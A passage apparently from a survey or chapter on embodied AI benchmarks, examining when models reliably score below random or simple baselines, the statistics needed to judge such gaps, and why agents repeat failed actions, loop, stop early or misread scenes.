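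Both the distance and the stopping point come from knowledge of the data, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their agent "exploits the characteristics of the dataset". Every route in Room-to-Room has between four and six moves, so five is never off by more than one. Keeping roughly to one heading also matters, because an agent that went forward or back at random would typically be only about two moves from its start after five. On the test set the baseline travelled 9.93 metres on average, the same as the average length of the shortest routes. It succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for a neural network trained on the task and 86.4% for people.

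Windecker, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *NaviTrace*, dispense with chance altogether. Their test uses still photographs, so it is not an embodied task in the full sense. A model reads an instruction such as "Go to the red car" and draws a path on the image. The software computes an error from the path's distance to an expert's path, the distance between their endpoints, and penalties for crossing unsafe ground. The baseline is a vertical line through the middle of the image, whatever the instruction. Its average error, 3,234.75, sets the zero point:

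score = 100 × (3,234.75 − error) / 3,234.75

On NaviTrace, a perfect path scores 100, and a path worse than a straight line ahead gets a negative score. Some models had negative scores, and the straight line ranked close behind o3. The line probably does well because people tend to point a camera in the direction they could walk. A negative score is therefore a different failure from doing worse than random action.

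### Why a simple rule is often the harder test

A uniform random agent wastes most of its actions undoing earlier ones or trying impossible ones. A fixed rule avoids much of that waste without using the images. In DeepPHY's pool game, a script that always played medium speed and top spin would have won every trial, just as GPT-4o-mini did. Several of the other 15 models beat the random agent under the same prompt, but none would have beaten the script.

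Models without images are another demanding baseline. In *DivScene*, a version of Llama 3.1 that received only text found the object 11.57% of the time, slightly more often than four of the seven open multimodal models, which did receive images. Those four had all beaten the random agent. *DivScene* included the positions of the agent and the target in its written instructions, so the text-only model may have used them to navigate. Even so, its score shows that a model can beat the random agent on this test without seeing the house.

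ALFRED reports a similar problem. In unfamiliar houses, a version of its model trained without images met 6.6% of the goal conditions, compared with 7.1% for the version trained with images. Comparison with the random agent, which had a 0% success rate, did not show how little vision was contributing.

However, a simple rule may beat a model because its designer built a good deal of their own knowledge into it. NaviTrace includes a second baseline that draws a straight line to the correct goal. It scored 51.89, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 34.38. But the baseline was given the goal's location, which the model had to work out from the photograph. When Windecker and colleagues gave Gemini the goal too, it beat the baseline with 56.55. The pool script has a similar advantage if someone picks it from the 27 possible shots after seeing which one wins. A fair comparison would require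 choosing the rule on one set of games and testing it on another.

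## When is a below-random score more than noise?

VILA-40B completed none of EmbodiedEval's 58 navigation tasks, and the random agent completed two. With 58 new tasks, the ranking could easily reverse. A significance test estimates how often a gap at least this large would appear between two equally good agents.

Fisher's exact test suits counts this small. The two agents had two successes in 116 attempts between them. If they were equally good, each success would be equally likely to come from either agent, so the random agent would get both about a quarter of the time and VILA-40B would get both another quarter. A gap of two tasks in either direction would therefore appear about half the time, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.50. Researchers usually call a difference significant only when p is below 0.05.

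Confidence intervals lead to the same conclusion. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would fail 58 tasks in a row about one time in 20, so VILA-40B's score of zero is consistent with any true rate up to about 5%. The random agent's two successes are consistent with a true rate from 0.4% to 12%.

No model could have scored significantly below random on navigation, because the random agent succeeded only twice. It would have needed six successes for a zero to be significantly lower (p = 0.03). Six models completed no social tasks, but the random agent completed only one of 34, so p is 1. On the 52 spatial questions, Oryx-34B got two right and the random agent got four, which gives p = 0.68. A score of zero would have given p = 0.12. Attribute questions were the only category where a model could have scored significantly below random, and all 19 models scored above it.

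Cheng and colleagues do not state how often they ran the random agent. Its percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, 18 of 328 in total, which is consistent with a single run. More runs would have given a better estimate of its success rate, but these comparisons would still be inconclusive. Even if many runs had confirmed a navigation success rate of exactly 2 in 58, an agent with that rate would still fail all 58 tasks 13% of the time. The chance of failing every task would drop below 5% only with 86 or more tasks.

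The models ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from their output. A second run would therefore have given much the same score, but a different set of tasks might have changed it. The models may also have completed one or two fewer tasks because of this setting, since Cheng and colleagues found that all of them did slightly better at temperature 1.

### Eleven low scores out of 95

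Nineteen models and five categories give 95 success rates, of which 11 are below the random agent's. The random agent scored zero in object interaction, so no model could score below it there. That leaves 76 comparisons in which a below-random score was possible.

With that many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. If the two agents were equally good in all 76, up to about four comparisons would reach p < 0.05, and the model would have the lower score in roughly half of those. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0007. None of the 11 low scores comes near either threshold; the smallest p-value among them is 0.50, for VILA-40B.

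Another check is to calculate how many low scores 19 random agents would produce. An agent with a true success rate of 1 in 34 has a 36% chance of completing none of the 34 social tasks, so 19 such agents would produce about seven zeros. The models produced six. Over all four categories, 19 agents with the random agent's measured rates would score below it about 31 times, while the models did so 11 times. The low scores look like chance results in a group of models that are mostly somewhat better than random.

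EmbodiedEval comes closest to showing a real shortfall in its partial-credit scores for object interaction, where the random agent met 6.18% of the goal conditions and VideoLLaMA2-7B met 1.63%. They would score roughly this if the random agent had half-finished 11 of the 89 tasks and the model had half-finished three. Those counts would give p = 0.048, which is weak evidence because the model's score is the lowest of 19. A proper test would need the results for each task.

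### A hundred games from one starting position

The gap in DeepPHY's pool game is far wider. The random agent won 48% of its trials and Qwen-72B won 18%. With 100 trials each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.48 × 0.52/100 + 0.18 × 0.82/100) ≈ 0.063

so the gap of 0.30 is about 4.8 standard errors (z ≈ 4.8). Luck would produce a gap that large about twice in a million comparisons.

But that calculation treats the trials as 100 independent pieces of evidence about pool, which they are not. GPT-4o-mini could hardly have won every trial on the eighth shot unless the balls started in the same places. Xu and colleagues also give its average winning shot as 7.5 and report that two models with fixed outputs won exactly half their trials, which suggests there were two starting positions instead of one. The number of trials is uncertain too, because Qwen-32B's 14.29% is one in seven, which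 no whole number of wins out of 100 can give.

The random agent's shots vary from trial to trial, and Qwen-72B's do to some extent, so many trials can establish that Qwen-72B wins less often than the random agent from this position. But the test samples only one or two positions, which is too few to predict results for pool in general.

DeepPHY's I-PHYRE results are better evidence because they come from 40 different puzzles. Qwen-7B solved 8 of them within ten attempts, and the random agent solved 25 on average. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.0002, which is below the threshold of 0.0005 after a Bonferroni correction for all 96 pairings of a model with a DeepPHY environment (0.05/96 ≈ 0.0005).

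Both agents faced the same puzzles, so a paired test is also possible, counting only the puzzles that one agent solved and the other did not. The published totals don't show how many puzzles both agents solved, but Qwen-7B is below random at either extreme. If the random agent also solved all eight of Qwen-7B's puzzles, the split is 17 to 0 and p is about 0.00002. If it solved none of them, the split is 25 to 8 and p is about 0.005.

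### The random score moves too

DeepPHY happens to show how much a random agent's score can vary. The random agent ignores images, yet on the 24 medium levels of Kinetix it scored 31.25% when the images were unlabelled and 40.28% when they were labelled. Of the 16 models tested on the unlabelled images, eight beat the lower score and none beat the higher one. Depending on which random score was used, either half or all of the models could have been reported as below random.

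Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored slightly below random in I-PHYRE, solving 58.33% of the puzzles compared with the random agent's average of 62.5%. But it scored higher than the single random run that Xu and colleagues also report, in which the agent solved 57.5%.

### Why −0.5, −5 and −40 can't be read off the same scale

In VS-Bench, Xu and colleagues give normalised scores without standard errors. A large negative score in this benchmark can be weaker evidence of below-random performance than a small one.

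In Overcooked, the lowest score of −0.5 reflects a random average of only 0.2 points per episode. Putting an onion in a pot earns two points, so an average of 0.2 amounts to one onion over ten episodes, the number each model played. The four models at −0.5 were below random because they never put an onion in a pot, which the random agents may have done once.

A score of −5.3 in Knights Archers Zombies is more serious. It means the model made no kills, while the random policy averaged about one per game. Most of the benchmark's games used ten episodes per model. If this one did too, an agent as good as the random one should have made about ten kills in total. Even if random play produced kills in only one game out of three, the chance of ten games without a kill would be (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. The shortfall is probably real, even though the score looks small.

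The below-random poker scores, by contrast, could be noise. Each model played 1,200 games, winning or losing at least one chip in each. If the deals were random, the standard error of the average result is at least 1/√1,200, or 0.029 chips. The scale from 0 to 100 covers only about 0.11 chips, so the standard error is at least 26 points. The worst poker score, Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro's −40.2, is therefore at most about one and a half standard errors below random.

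Poker is one of ten games in the overall average, so its error alone gives that average an error of at least 2.6 points. The overall scores of −0.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and −0.9 for Doubao are therefore indistinguishable from zero. Llama 3.2's −6.3 and Grok 2 Vision's −6.7 are further below zero, but both depend heavily on the MPE game, and we can't tell whether they are reliably below random without the spread of results across MPE episodes. Xu and colleagues' statement that four models did worse than random agents correctly describes the averages, but the averages for Claude and Doubao are too close to zero to show that those models play worse than random.

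### A random mover and a skilled guesser

A test also needs the right chance baseline. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) used two in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*. Their benchmark has 90 tasks for a simulated robot arm, most of which show a cue and then hide it. In one, the arm must pick out a cube of the colour shown earlier. They tested π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions directly into arm movements, after further training on 14 of the tasks. The model received only the current images and had no memory of earlier ones.

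Random movements succeeded once in 4,500 episodes, while π0.5 averaged 21.1%. Random movements almost never pick anything up, so beating them shows only that the model can operate the arm. The second chance level assumes a policy that handles objects perfectly but picks at random among *k* candidates, and so succeeds 1/*k* of the time.

Seven of the 14 tasks offered such a choice, and π0.5 made 20 attempts at each. The published figures fit three tasks with five candidates, one with six and three with three. The expected number of successes from guessing is then

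20 × (3/5 + 1/6 + 3/3) ≈ 35.3

with a standard deviation of 5.1. π0.5 succeeded 33 times, less than half a standard deviation below. Cherepanov and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence that the model used the cue, and they do not call it worse than chance.

A low score on one task can be noise when a model is tested on several. When π0.5 had to remember one of five shapes, it succeeded once in 20 attempts, while guessing would average four successes. A guesser succeeds at most once about 7% of the time, but over seven tasks, the chance of at least one result that unlikely is around 40%.

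The 33 successes don't prove that π0.5 was guessing, either. The second chance level assumes perfect handling, but a real arm drops things. If the arm completed only 80% of its attempts after the model chose, the model must have chosen correctly about 29% of the time to reach 33 successes, compared with 25% for guessing. The same score could therefore come from a model that remembered a little but had an unreliable arm, or from one that guessed and handled objects well.

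Cherepanov and colleagues also avoided counting related episodes as independent evidence. On the three longest tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 60 episodes, compared with 58 of 220 on the other 11 tasks. Fisher's test on the episodes would give a p-value of about two in a million, but the researchers shuffled whole tasks instead. Only three of the 364 ways to choose three tasks from 14 give a total as low as the one observed, so p = 3/364, or about 0.008. The result is still significant, but much less strongly, because it now depends on 14 tasks rather than 280 episodes.

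### Three verdicts

Comparing a model with a random agent can show that the model scores reliably below random, show that it scores above random, or leave it unclear which is better.

| Model and test | Model's result | Chance result | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all EmbodiedEval tasks | 82 of 328 | 18 of 328 | below 0.001 | Above random |
| VILA-40B, all EmbodiedEval tasks | 21 of 328 | 18 of 328 | 0.74 | Indistinguishable |
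| VILA-40B, EmbodiedEval navigation | 0 of 58 | 2 of 58 | 0.50 | Indistinguishable |
| π0.5, seven choice tasks | 33 of 140 | 35.3 expected | 0.65 | Indistinguishable from guessing |
| Qwen-7B, I-PHYRE, ten attempts | 8 of 40 | 25 of 40 on average | 0.0002 | Below random |
| Qwen-72B, DeepPHY pool | 18% | 48% | 0.000002 | Below random from the position tested, unknown elsewhere |

VILA-40B's navigation score is statistically indistinguishable from the random agent's, but 58 tasks are too few to tell whether its true success rate is the same, somewhat higher or somewhat lower. All 19 models in EmbodiedEval scored above the random agent overall, but only nine did so significantly by Fisher's test. The other ten, all open models, have not been shown to be better than random on the benchmark as a whole, which matters more than the 11 low scores in single categories.

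A score reliably below random needs an explanation in a way that the other verdicts don't, because something in the model's choices or in the test must be lowering the score.

A model can reliably score below random without having useful knowledge that it applies backwards. Someone who reliably scores 30% on a true-or-false test does know something, because reversing every answer would give 70%. Qwen-7B's result in I-PHYRE can't be interpreted this way. On the first attempt it solved 5 of the 40 puzzles and the random agent averaged about 8, a difference well within noise. It solved three more on the second attempt and none after that, while the random agent kept finding new solutions. Qwen-7B's shortfall became reliable only because it stopped solving new puzzles.

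### What a benchmark should report

The most useful addition to a percentage score, and the easiest to make, is the raw count. "0 of 58 against 2 of 58" shows that the scores differ by only two successes, which "0% against 3.45%" hides. Each score, including zero, should also have an interval. Cherepanov and colleagues give one for the tasks on which π0.5 never succeeded. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

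A random agent takes almost no compute to run, so testers can run it hundreds of times and publish the average and the spread. A model then has to attempt fewer tasks to show whether it scores below random. Suppose the random agent succeeds 5% of the time and a model succeeds half as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shortfall, testers need about 900 tasks if they run each agent once, but only about 500 if they already know the random rate precisely. When the random agent succeeds 48% of the time, about 60 tasks are enough to detect a model that succeeds half as often, even with one run each. Real shortfalls are therefore harder to detect when the random score is low, and EmbodiedEval's categories, with 34 to 95 tasks each, were too small to reliably detect a drop from 5% to 2.5%.

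Extra runs do not make up for a lack of variety in the tasks, as the pool game shows. Testers should state how many different starting positions they used and treat the positions, not the episodes, as the sample. They should also give every agent the same positions and publish the results for each position, so that others can run paired tests. The evaluation code for MIKASA-Robo-VLA makes pairing easy by giving each numbered episode the same random seed, and so the same starting state, in every run.

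## Why do models repeat failed actions or stop too early?

Qwen-7B scored below random in I-PHYRE because it stopped solving new puzzles after two attempts. Models that move through simulated buildings and mazes often fail in similar ways. Some push against the same obstacle until they run out of steps, and others answer before they have looked around. Either behavior can make a model fail where a random agent would succeed by luck.

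### From a failed action to an action loop

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen is standing slightly too far from a mug, and its model chooses "pick up the mug". The simulator rejects the action. Nothing has moved, so the next image is the same, and so are the goal and the list of options. If the harness keeps no history, the model gets the same input as before and will probably choose "pick up the mug" again. This is the simplest action loop, a sequence of actions repeated within one attempt without progress.

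Models can repeat a failed action even when the prompt includes a history, which should help because it records the failure. The record is a line of text beside an image and a goal that both still suggest picking up the mug. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used a harness with a very explicit record. After a failed action, the model received a message that named the action and added, "The view did not change. Try a different next action." RoboBrain2.0, an open model built for embodied tasks, still repeated its request after 84.3% of failed actions in one of the paper's two simulators.

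A random agent ignores the message too, but it also ignores the image, so with ten options it repeats a failed action only 10% of the time.

### What sampling temperature changes

A language model gives every candidate for its next word a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word. The sampling temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates:

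*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *z*ᵢ is the score of candidate *i*. At a temperature of 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the leader more, and at 0 the software always takes it. Higher temperatures even out the odds, and a very high one comes close to a uniform random choice.

Say that after a failed "pick up", a model gives the same action a probability of 90% and two others 5% each. At temperature 0, it repeats the action for as long as that action stays in the lead. At temperature 1, it repeats it nine more times on average before trying anything else. At temperature 2, the odds become 68%, 16% and 16%, and it repeats the action about twice more. A random agent with the same three options repeats it half a time on average. So a temperature of 1 offers a way out of the loop, but a slow one if the model is confident. (Real models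 usually write some reasoning first, and the temperature affects every word of it, so nobody can work out the odds of an action this neatly.)

In EmbodiedEval, models scored slightly better at temperature 1 than at temperature 0. After looking at individual cases, Cheng and colleagues attributed the difference to models getting stuck in repeated errors at temperature 0. They still used temperature 0 for the published results, partly because they wanted the scores to reflect a model's own ability to recognise a mistake and recover from it.

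*Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) tested an embodied planner at nine temperature settings. The planner scored 52.6% at temperature 0, peaked at 60.0% at 1.25, and fell to 47.0% at 2. It drafts several actions and compares them, so the gain may have come from more varied drafts rather than from escaping loops.

*Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) counted repeated actions by agents built on diffusion language models, which refine a whole stretch of text over several passes instead of writing it word by word. The agents repeated more actions at lower temperatures in 21 of 24 comparisons. Difficulty also matters. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), a model solving an artificial graph problem looped mainly at low temperatures, and it hardly looped at any temperature on an easier version.

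Adding randomness does not help every model, though. RoboBrain2.0 completed 27.0% of the tasks in one of Albinhassan's simulators at temperature 0, but none in three runs at temperature 1. In the other simulator, its score fell from 9.7% to 3.5%.

A low temperature also can't be the only reason that models score below random. In VS-Bench, Xu and colleagues ran all 15 models at a temperature of 1.0, and some still scored below random, including the four that killed no zombies. The failed games they examined include a different kind of persistence in the board game Breakthrough, where models kept advancing their own pieces and overlooked weaknesses that lost them the match. Those moves were all legal and changed the board, so an unchanged view did not cause this persistence.

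### Loops in which every action works

Models can also repeat themselves when no action fails. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 17 visual tasks, including jigsaws, mazes and control of a simulated robot arm. In a four-piece jigsaw, GPT-5 swapped the same two pieces six times in a row. Every swap worked, but every second one undid the swap before it.

In *Where to Look* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B had to find the position from which a given view was visible. In one attempt, it moved forward twice in its first four steps and then turned on the spot 35 times, until its 40-step budget ran out. Its view changed with every turn, but its history listed only its actions, not the images, so it had no record of which directions it had already examined. In another attempt, it made 12 moves among only four positions.

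A summary can lose the same information. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a household agent picked up a dog figurine and had to put it on a desk with a black handle. There were two desks, and the agent alternated between them for eight moves in a row without trying to put the figurine down. Its harness had it summarise its history to keep the prompt short, and the summary left out that the agent had already inspected both desks.

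More randomness would not have given either agent a record of where it had already looked. *Where to Look* also shows a version of its model that kept images in its history and reached the right view, but that version had received extra training for the task, so the comparison doesn't show how much the images helped and how much the training did.

### The Lockbox experiment

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) tried to disrupt loops as well as describe them. Their task was a lockbox, a type of mechanical puzzle that biologists have given to cockatoos and mice. It is a wooden panel with four movable parts, called joints, two of which are sliding bars and two of which rotate. Each joint has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent has to discover these dependencies by trying to move the joints, and it succeeds when it moves one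 particular joint.

In the first experiment, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 chose which joints to move, and a robot arm with a soft hand moved them. Before each choice, the arm returned to its resting position and the model received a new observation. This was either a colour image alone, a colour image with depth readings, or a written list of every joint's true position. o1 had ten trials with each type of observation, all from the same starting position, with up to 20 steps per trial.

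It solved eight of the ten trials with every form of input. It reached that total by step 11 with colour images and by step 15 with the written list. Results with depth images mostly fell in between. A hand-designed strategy based on how people solve such puzzles solved every trial, 80% of them within nine steps.

o1 was slowest with the written list but most accurate at describing what its last action had done. Its descriptions were wrong in about 22% of steps with colour images, 27% with depth images, and 5% with the written list, where the errors contradicted information in its own prompt. Zenkri and Brock suspected that some of the visual errors helped by leading the model to try something new.

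These results are only a hint, because a difference of four steps between two sets of ten trials could easily be luck. The depth images also led to more errors than the colour images but not to faster solutions, which does not fit the simplest version of the idea.

The second experiment tested the idea directly in a simulated lockbox, without images. Zenkri and Brock used GPT-4o because the many trials would have been too expensive with o1. After each action, there was a fixed probability that the simulator would report the opposite of what had happened, such as that a joint had stayed still when it had moved. The lockbox itself always behaved normally. They tested seven probabilities, from 0% to 60%, and ran three sets of ten trials at each, 210 in all.

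With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved 7 of 30 trials (23.3%). With 40% of the reports falsified, it solved about 2.85 times as many, which corresponds to 20 of 30. Higher rates of false reports lowered its success again. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.002 for the improvement, or about 0.01 after correcting for picking the best of six noise levels, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Reports that are wrong 40% of the time carry very little information, since at 50% they would be no better than a coin toss. GPT-4o did best with these reports, which suggests that it had been making poor use of the accurate ones. Zenkri and Brock also warn against treating the higher score as better reasoning. They did not report a random policy's score, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o's 23.3% was above or below chance.

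To find out why false reports helped, they looked for loops, which they defined as sequences of three or more actions that appeared at least twice in a trial. With accurate reports, about 80% of trials contained a loop. The share was about a quarter lower at the 40% noise level and rose again with more noise. Across the experiment, success was lower where loops were more common (r = −0.69). Their explanation, as in the kitchen example, is that when a joint fails to move, the model receives the same state as before, and a false report changes that input.

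The evidence that loops cause failure is weaker than the evidence from success rates. A failed trial runs to the step limit, while a successful one may end after a few steps, before the agent has time to repeat itself. Failed trials would therefore contain more loops even if loops did no harm.

The definition of a loop is also broad. Four joints allow only 64 different three-action sequences (4³), so an agent choosing joints at random for 20 steps would repeat at least one sequence in roughly three quarters of its trials. If the simulated trials also had a 20-step limit, GPT-4o's 80% is about what random choice would produce in trials that run to the end.

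Zenkri and Brock describe the simulation as evidence for a plausible mechanism, not as a direct explanation of the robot's results, which came from a different model. They tested only one company's models on one layout of the puzzle, and newer models have since overtaken them. They compared the models with a program based on human strategies, not with people working on the same box.

### How often models recover after a failed action

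Albinhassan and colleagues measured loops on a larger and more varied set of tasks in two household simulators, with 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld. The models chose one action at a time from a first-person view, with at most 20 steps in VirtualHome and 55 in ALFWorld. Three of the models are versions of Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the other three are open models designed for embodied tasks.

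In the table, "repeats" is the percentage of failed actions after which the model immediately made the same request. "Loops" is the percentage of all tasks with at least five identical requests in a row or six steps of alternating between two actions. "Recovers" is the percentage of tasks with at least one failed action that the model went on to complete.

| Model | VirtualHome: repeats | Loops | Recovers | ALFWorld: repeats | Loops | Recovers |
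|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 74.5 | 45.5 | 5.4 | 71.8 | 94.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.0 | 79.5 | 9.3 | 41.7 | 72.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.3 | 9.5 | 37.9 | 18.4 | 42.5 | 25.7 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 59.6 | 43.5 | 17.4 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 0 |
| Embodied-R1.5-8B | 4.6 | 58.0 | 0.7 | 52.1 | 92.5 | 5.3 |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 62.1 | 50.0 | 22.0 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 7.2 |

This definition of a loop is much stricter than the one in the Lockbox study. A random agent with ten options would almost never make five identical requests in a row, so the length of the episodes does not explain these loops.

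Within the Qwen family, the largest model repeated failed requests far less often and recovered far more often than the smaller ones. The loop rate in VirtualHome doesn't follow the same order, because the software ended an episode after too many failed actions. The smallest model often reached that limit before a long loop developed, while the mid-sized one chose actions that worked but didn't advance the task.

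A model can get stuck in a loop even if it rarely repeats the exact request that failed. In VirtualHome, Embodied-R1.5 repeated a failed request only 4.6% of the time but looped in 58% of tasks. In one trace, it reached the right appliance, failed to operate it, and then turned its view back and forth.

Unlike the kitchen example, many loops involve no failed action. In VirtualHome, Qwen3.5-9B had a failed action in 53.5% of its tasks and a loop in 79.5%, so at least 26% of its tasks had a loop but no failed action.

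A failed action predicted a failed task in VirtualHome but barely did in ALFWorld. In VirtualHome, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen completed 22 of the 58 tasks in which an action failed (38%) and 103 of the 142 in which every action worked (73%). In ALFWorld, it completed 26 of the 101 tasks in which an action failed (26%) and 10 of the 33 in which every action worked (30%).

In a VisGym maze, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated two moves that had already failed. It saw the maze from above and had to steer a blue circle to a red square. On its eighth action, it tried to go left and received the message "Cannot move into a wall." It wrote that a wall was in the way and tried up, which was also blocked. It then explored a passage below, found a dead end and came back. On actions 17 and 18, back in the same position, it tried left and then up again and hit the same two walls. Its history contained every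 earlier image and message, but it did not use that information.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label all of VisGym's attempts, and it found action loops in more than 60% of them. Claude's maze attempt is a reason to be cautious about these labels. GPT-4.1 cited six moves as evidence that Claude kept retrying blocked directions, but only the last two were real repeats. The other four started from other squares, where Claude had not yet tried that direction or where the way was open.

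Recent models still get stuck. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly fell off a platform while trying to reach someone. At round 81 it wrote, "I keep dropping off the platform," and planned a more direct approach, but at round 100 it was still looking for a way to reach the person. In another task, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon started from the same place and had to find a staff member and learn a meeting time. Gemini-4-Argon succeeded, but GPT-6-Astra did not get the reply it needed. These are single episodes, so they don't show how often current models fail like this or which of the two models is better.

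### Stopping before the task is done

Attempts in VisGym tended to end either after a few steps or at the step limit. In many of the long failures, the model got stuck in a loop. The short failures happened because the model chose "stop" or answered too soon.

The clearest cases of stopping too early are in VisGym's Zoom-In Puzzle, where the model has to put differently zoomed views of a picture in order. In some attempts, the model stopped on its first step and left the views in their scrambled starting order, which guarantees failure. The easy version has four views and 24 possible orders, so an agent that shuffled them once at random before stopping would be right about 4% of the time. In the robot-arm tasks, some attempts ended before the arm was anywhere near its target.

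Some models explicitly gave up. Gemma 3 27B quit a matchstick puzzle at step 13 of 30, and other attempts ended with statements such as "This is unsolvable", although every VisGym task can be solved within the step limit. When Wang and colleagues removed the messages about invalid moves, models stopped early less often, largely because they had been giving up when told a move was invalid, though the same messages could also help them break out of a loop. Other attempts ended early because the model misread the image and mistook an unfinished puzzle for a finished one.

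EmbodiedEval (Cheng et al.) lists answering before exploring fully as a common error and attributes it to overconfidence. In one example, Qwen-VL-Max was looking for electronic devices in a bedroom. It turned on the spot a few times, treated the room as explored, and answered "laptop, desk lamp, and phone". The correct answer included a television and no phone. In another episode, a model had to compare the number of flower pots in two rooms. After some turning and a little walking, it wrote that it believed it had seen both rooms, and answered.

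An invented example shows how much stopping early can reduce accuracy. An agent must count the cups in a flat with five rooms. It starts in one room and needs four steps to enter and inspect each further room. Each room has a 50% chance of containing any cups, and the agent never miscounts. If it answers with the number it has seen so far, it is right only when the rooms it skipped contain no cups.

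| Rooms inspected | Steps used, including the answer | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.25% |
| 2 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 9 | 25% |
| 4 | 13 | 50% |
| 5 | 17 | 100% |

The agent that answers from the first room is right half as often as a random guess among eight answers, even though it recognises every cup it sees. It treats a partial count as complete, and a good test includes partial counts as tempting wrong answers. With a budget of 24 steps, it could have seen the whole flat in 17.

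A random agent also stops early when many of its options end the attempt, as in EmbodiedEval's questions, but it loses nothing by this because it doesn't use its observations. If "stop" is only one of 30 options, the random agent takes 30 steps on average and may reach places that a model stopping on its first step does not. Its score might still be low, because it also has to stop in the right place.

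Early stopping therefore puts a model below random only if the agent can end the attempt and the model's early choice is worse than a random one. In EmbodiedEval's navigation and object tasks, the agent can't end the attempt. On the benchmark's attribute questions, answering early may explain part of the gap between the models' scores and the human score, but it didn't push any model below chance.

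Some models also run out of steps more often than they stop too soon. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B failed 44.8% of tasks by reaching the step limit and 13.4% by wrongly declaring them done. In VirtualHome, Embodied-R1.5 failed in both ways about equally often, running out of steps in 50% of tasks and wrongly declaring another 49% done.

### Do loops cause the low scores?

The episodes with the jigsaw, the two desks and the maze show that loops happen, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they can't show how many tasks the models failed because of loops. Albinhassan and colleagues' rates show that loops are common, and that within one model family the largest model repeats itself less and succeeds more. But larger models are usually also better at recognising objects and planning, so this is only a correlation, as is the r = −0.69 in the Lockbox study.

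The experiments provide causal evidence because each changed one condition and kept the task the same. False reports raised GPT-4o's success in the simulated lockbox, and a moderate temperature raised the embodied planner's score. But both changes affect every choice a model makes, not only its repeats, so the experiments show that noise can help without showing whether it helps by breaking loops.

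Two studies found fewer loops alongside lower success. In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, one method of choosing actions led to fewer repeats and fewer completed tasks than the standard method on a household benchmark. An agent that stops repeating a failed action still has to find one that works. In VisGym, removing the messages about blocked moves lowered the average success of all four models tested, yet GPT-4.1 found fewer loops in their attempts. Wang and colleagues call this surprising and suspect that the models also failed in ways the labels did not cover.

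Telling a model not to repeat itself is evidently not enough. EmbodiedEval already warned models against circling in its prompt, and Albinhassan and colleagues asked for a different action in their failure message. A better test would have the harness remove a failed action from the list of options until the view changes, while keeping the model, images and temperature the same. The random agent would need the same rule, since it also wastes steps on actions that have just failed. If the model then scored above the random agent instead of below it, repeated failures would have been lowering its score. If both improved equally, the rule would only have made the task easier.

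## Is the fault in seeing or in acting?

A model that fails to fetch a cup may have misread the scene, for example by missing the cup, placing it on the left instead of the right, or treating it as within reach when it was two metres away. Or it may have read the scene correctly and still chosen a useless action, such as walking past the cup. Better vision would help only in the first case. The repeated "pick up" in the last section fits both explanations, since the model may have misjudged the distance, or judged it correctly and failed to act on it.

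### How a consistent error does worse than guessing

Occasional misreading lowers a score but doesn't push it below random. Suppose an agent must take two turns, each either left or right, and can't go back. A random agent gets both right 25% of the time. A model that confuses left and right on a share *q* of its turns gets both right with probability (1 − *q*)². If it is wrong on 30% of turns, it succeeds 49% of the time. At 50% it matches the random agent, at 60% its success rate falls to 16%, and at 100% it never succeeds. The model scores below random only if it is wrong more often than right, which takes a consistent error and not just poor vision.

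Taking the wrong viewpoint is one such error. If a person facing the agent says "the cup is on my left", the cup is on the agent's right. An agent that always interprets "left" from its own viewpoint goes to the wrong side whenever the speaker is facing it. If speakers face it in 80% of the tasks and look the same way as it does in the rest, it picks the correct side 20% of the time, compared with 50% for a random agent. Cheng and colleagues list misread phrases such as "to my left" among the common errors in EmbodiedEval.

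An error in the command can have the same effect. *UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated Hong Kong, where a model turns by giving an angle and positive angles turn it right. In mathematics, positive angles usually turn anticlockwise, or left. A model that mistakenly used that convention would turn away from a shop it had correctly seen on its right.

UrbanGround's orientation questions are a partial check on such reversals. They test where places are relative to the agent and have four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Of the 12 models, only Gemini-3.1-Pro scored lower, at 23.3%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 60 questions, which would mean it got 14 right, where guessing would average 15. To score significantly below chance, it would have had to get eight or fewer right.

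An average score can also hide a consistent swap of left and right. If ahead, behind, left and right were equally common as correct answers, a model that always swapped left and right but made no other mistakes would score 50%, twice the chance level. Publishing which wrong answers the model chose would reveal the swap. Testers could also switch the words "left" and "right" in the list of actions and see whether the model's score rose.

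### Invented objects and mistimed actions

Some errors in EmbodiedEval are clearly errors in seeing. Cheng and colleagues found that models described objects that weren't there, such as the phone in the bedroom mentioned in the last section, and overlooked small objects such as laptops and keys. These errors matter even in tasks that don't involve answering a question, because an agent can't fetch keys it hasn't noticed.

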